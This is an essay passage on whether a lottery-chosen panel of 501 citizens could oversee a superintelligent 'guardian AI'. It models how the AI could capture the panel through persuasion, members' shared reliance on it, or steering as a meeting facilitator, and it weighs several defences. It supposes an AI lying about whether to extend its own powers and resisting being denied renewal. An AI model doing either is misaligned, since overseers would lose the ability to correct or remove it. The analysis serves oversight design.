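Suppose 30% of the population would side with the AI in any dispute. On a randomly chosen panel of 501, these people would have practically no chance of being a majority. If the AI persuades 29% of everyone else, the chance that most of the panel sides with it rises to about 50%. If it persuades 36%, the chance is about 99%. In the experiment with the debaters, AI models persuaded 48% of their opponents, at least for a few minutes.

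A human could not hope to bribe 36% of the other 700 million adults, which is about 250 million people. An AI that already taught or advised most of those adults could reach that many through its normal work.

Small, lasting changes matter too when opinion is closely divided, and redrawing the panel every year gives the AI more chances.

| Share of the population on the AI's side | Chance of a captured majority in one year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
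|---|---|---|
| 40% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 45% | 1% | 12% |
| 47% | 9% | 61% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% |

A higher threshold would help by giving people more time to notice that public opinion was shifting. If the AI needed two-thirds of the panel to renew its powers, it would have to win 334 votes. With 55% of the population on its side, it would almost never get them, although it would nearly always win a simple majority. With 70%, it would get them about 95% of the time. But if the AI were trustworthy and 60% of people supported it for good reasons, a two-thirds rule would almost always end its protection.

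### One source behind 501 votes

Even if nobody on the panel favours the AI, relying on it for information can undo the benefit of a large panel, because Condorcet's theorem assumes that members make their mistakes independently. A secret ballot doesn't guarantee that independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that shared evidence can mislead even people who never discuss a question.

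A simple model shows how little dependence is needed. Each member follows a shared source with probability *π* and otherwise relies on their own judgement, which is right with probability *p*. When the source is wrong, a member votes correctly only by ignoring it and then judging correctly. The majority is likely to be right only if

$$(1-\pi)\,p > \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \pi < 1-\frac{1}{2p}.$$

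For members who are right 55% of the time, the limit is about 9%. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) gives a more general limit that also covers votes with more than two options. The table shows what happens to the panel of 501.

| Chance that a member follows the source | Majority is right when the source is right | Majority is right when the source is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 5% | over 99.9% | 84% |
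| 10% | over 99.9% | 41% |
| 15% | over 99.9% | 7% |
| 20% | over 99.9% | 0.3% |

If only one vote in five follows the AI, the panel is right almost exactly when the AI is right, so its 501 members provide little more protection than trusting the AI alone would. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) makes the same point about larger electorates. This dependence would also be hard to detect by comparing individual members. Karge shows that if the source is as accurate as the members, the correlation between any two votes is *π*², or only 0.04 here.

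Better-informed members could resist for longer. The limit would rise to 29% if each member were right 70% of the time, and to 44% if each were right 90% of the time. Training members is therefore worthwhile, provided the AI does not supply the training.

A good track record makes the problem worse because it gives members a reason to follow the AI more often. If the AI had been right about every question for ten years and was wrong, or lied, only about whether to extend its own powers, the panel would probably follow it on that question too.

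### AI facilitators

An AI that ran the panel's meetings could influence the result without arguing for anything. The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age.
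2. One AI model drafts many possible group statements.
3. Another model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system counts these predictions as if they were votes.
4. The group ranks the most successful drafts and criticises the winner, and the machine revises it.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. The groups also ended up less divided. After the round of criticism, the statements gave minority views more than their proportional weight, which could help an oversight panel when a few members have noticed something the rest have missed.

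But the machine searches for wording that people will endorse, which doesn't show whether their worries are justified. It also relies on predicted votes, so it could misrepresent people whose views are hard for the model to predict.

Tessler and colleagues tested groups of up to five. With hundreds of people, nobody could easily check whether a statement reflected what everyone had written. They suggest merging opinions in stages so that people can inspect each stage. The panel of 501 could sit at about fifty tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine these into five regional statements, and then combine those into one. Members could at least check their own table's statement. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a different system, in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would save time, but on an oversight panel it would replace the human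 judgement that the panel exists to provide.

Other experiments show both the danger and the benefit of AI facilitators. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people, in groups of three, divide real money between charities. AI facilitators did not bring the groups significantly closer to agreement, but they shifted the share that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having a facilitator and said that it made the discussion more inclusive, although it did not make participation more equal. They also reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the AI steered the result. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) reports that studies repeatedly find this gap between how facilitation feels and what it achieves.

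A shift of that size could decide a close vote. If 225 members supported the AI and 276 opposed it, moving 5.5% of the panel would change 28 votes and give the AI a majority of 253 to 248. This is only an illustration, because a decision about dividing money between charities is easier to influence than a vote on an AI's powers. The finding still suggests that members' satisfaction with a facilitator is poor evidence of its neutrality.

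*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. The researchers gave 138 groups of three a hiring decision in which each person held information that the others lacked, so a group could identify the best candidate only by sharing it. The share of groups that unanimously chose the best candidate was 32.6% without help and 56.5% with an AI that summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and raised objections.

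This facilitator did not know which candidate was best, but a guardian AI would know which verdict suited it and should therefore never facilitate its own review. A separate, much simpler system could summarise discussions and encourage quiet members, and people could run the meetings themselves if they came to distrust it.

### Rost's argument that checks fail together

A deeper objection is that no group of humans, however chosen, could judge a superintelligence. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. When one check on human rulers is weak, the others still work. If a central bank explains its decisions badly, for example, legislators can still question its governor, see whether inflation is on target and appoint someone else.

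Rost argues that three checks would fail together with a superintelligence. Each check requires somebody who can evaluate the AI independently. Citizens could not follow its reasons well enough to accept them as legitimate, and overseers could not assess its performance well enough to hold it accountable. Nobody could contest its decisions effectively, so people would live under its power even if it always used that power kindly.

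If three independent checks each miss one serious problem in ten, all three will miss the same problem only one time in a thousand. That rises to one in ten if they all depend on the same ability and fail whenever it is lacking.

A lottery can't solve this problem, because it determines who sits on the panel but can't enable any of them to follow reasoning that is beyond every human. A larger panel can't solve it either if its members all share the same limits. Appointed experts would have a somewhat better chance, but Rost's argument applies to them too once the gap between them and the superintelligence is wide enough.

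Rost distinguishes reasoning that is hidden from reasoning that people could not understand even if they saw all of it. Better research tools might reveal hidden reasoning. If most of the AI's important decisions turned out to be understandable, the objection would be much weaker.

Overseers might also judge the AI by its results, as patients judge a surgeon. Rost replies that a superintelligence could influence the measures people use to judge it, and might be the only one able to tell whether those measures were good. Even without such influence, a long peaceful period would hardly show that a guardian AI was working. If the chance of a catastrophe without the AI were 1% a year, there would still be an 82% chance of twenty peaceful years.

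Rost's argument is strongest against giving an AI broad authority that it keeps indefinitely. It is weaker against a panel that only has to withhold permission, because people can refuse to renew powers they don't understand. They would lose whatever protection the AI had provided, and the refusal would matter only if the AI accepted it or could not prevent it. Rost assumes that the AI at least tries to carry out its mandate, and a panel facing a hostile AI would be in a worse position.

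### Testing four defences

Members would have to understand less if they were asked narrow questions, as Bagg recommends. Rost similarly suggests restricting such an AI to areas where people can judge the outcome. But people can only judge well if their records are accurate, so they would need instruments and logs that the AI does not control. An AI could also do great harm without breaking any rule, because nobody can write rules against dangers they have not imagined.

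Rival AI advisers could tell the panel what the guardian AI leaves out. Carro and colleagues found that lay people did better after hearing two AIs argue than after hearing one, but *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) raises the concern that jargon, long answers and other distractions can skew their judgement. Rost also thinks that several AIs may need to check each other. This defence works only if the rivals are nearly as capable as the guardian AI and don't share its errors. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides of a dispute use the same AI systems, the companies that supply them gain power because they can decide what the systems will argue for. The advisers should therefore come from separate suppliers, and none of them should owe its position to the guardian AI.

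If only humans briefed members, the AI could not talk to them directly, and claims would reach them only as fast as humans could present them. Commenting on the 2023 blog post *Fung and Lessig*, one reader thought that juries could resist AI manipulation better than voters because they hear evidence and deliberate in person. Another asked who decides what counts as evidence. That question is even harder if the briefers get their own information from the AI. *Just the Facts* suggests that most of the persuasive effect came from facts, so a human who passed on facts the AI had selected might also pass on much of its influence. Human inspectors who gather evidence themselves would provide better protection, but there may be areas where only an AI can gather it.

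A physical draw would remove the need to trust software. The IETF's method lets anyone recompute a result, but people who suspected a superintelligence of tampering with computers might not believe their own machine. Officials could instead give each of a billion adults a nine-digit number and draw the digits as numbered balls in front of observers. Picking 501 people would take 4,509 balls, or about twelve and a half hours at one every ten seconds. Paper copies of the register would let residents confirm that each number belonged to a real person. This is an easy defence against a manipulated appointment, but it does not help members once they have taken their seats.

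### An AI that doesn't want to influence anyone

A guardian AI might influence its overseers without intending to. In one version of the experiment in *Just the Facts*, the AI was instructed to provide facts and counterarguments but had no goal of persuading anyone. Belief in conspiracy theories still fell by 11.6 points, about as much as when the AI was trying to persuade. The influence was probably good for people in this case.

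Suppose the guardian AI teaches children, answers adults' questions and never says anything it believes is false. It would still have to decide which risks to mention first, which experts to recommend and which words to use. People who learned from it would tend to think about danger in its terms, which would make their votes less independent even if they never discussed the AI itself. If support for the AI rose from 45% to 55% of the population over ten years, the panel's majority would go from almost always sceptical to almost always friendly. The yearly draw would accurately reflect the change in the population, without anyone having manipulated anything.

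Growing support could be justified, since an AI that had protected people well for ten years would deserve more trust than a new one. But a panel's approval would look the same whether its members had good reasons to trust the AI or had lost the habit of questioning it.

A lottery could also help test whether being taught by the AI changes how people judge it. If countries chose some schools by lot to teach without the AI, researchers could later compare how former pupils from both groups of schools judged the same evidence about it. Comparing heavy users with people who avoid the AI would not settle this question, because those who avoid it may have been suspicious from the start. Large differences between the former pupils would suggest that the AI's teaching had changed how they judged it, but would not show which group judged it better. Some children would lose an excellent teacher, and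 it would take many years for the first of them to be old enough to serve on the panel.
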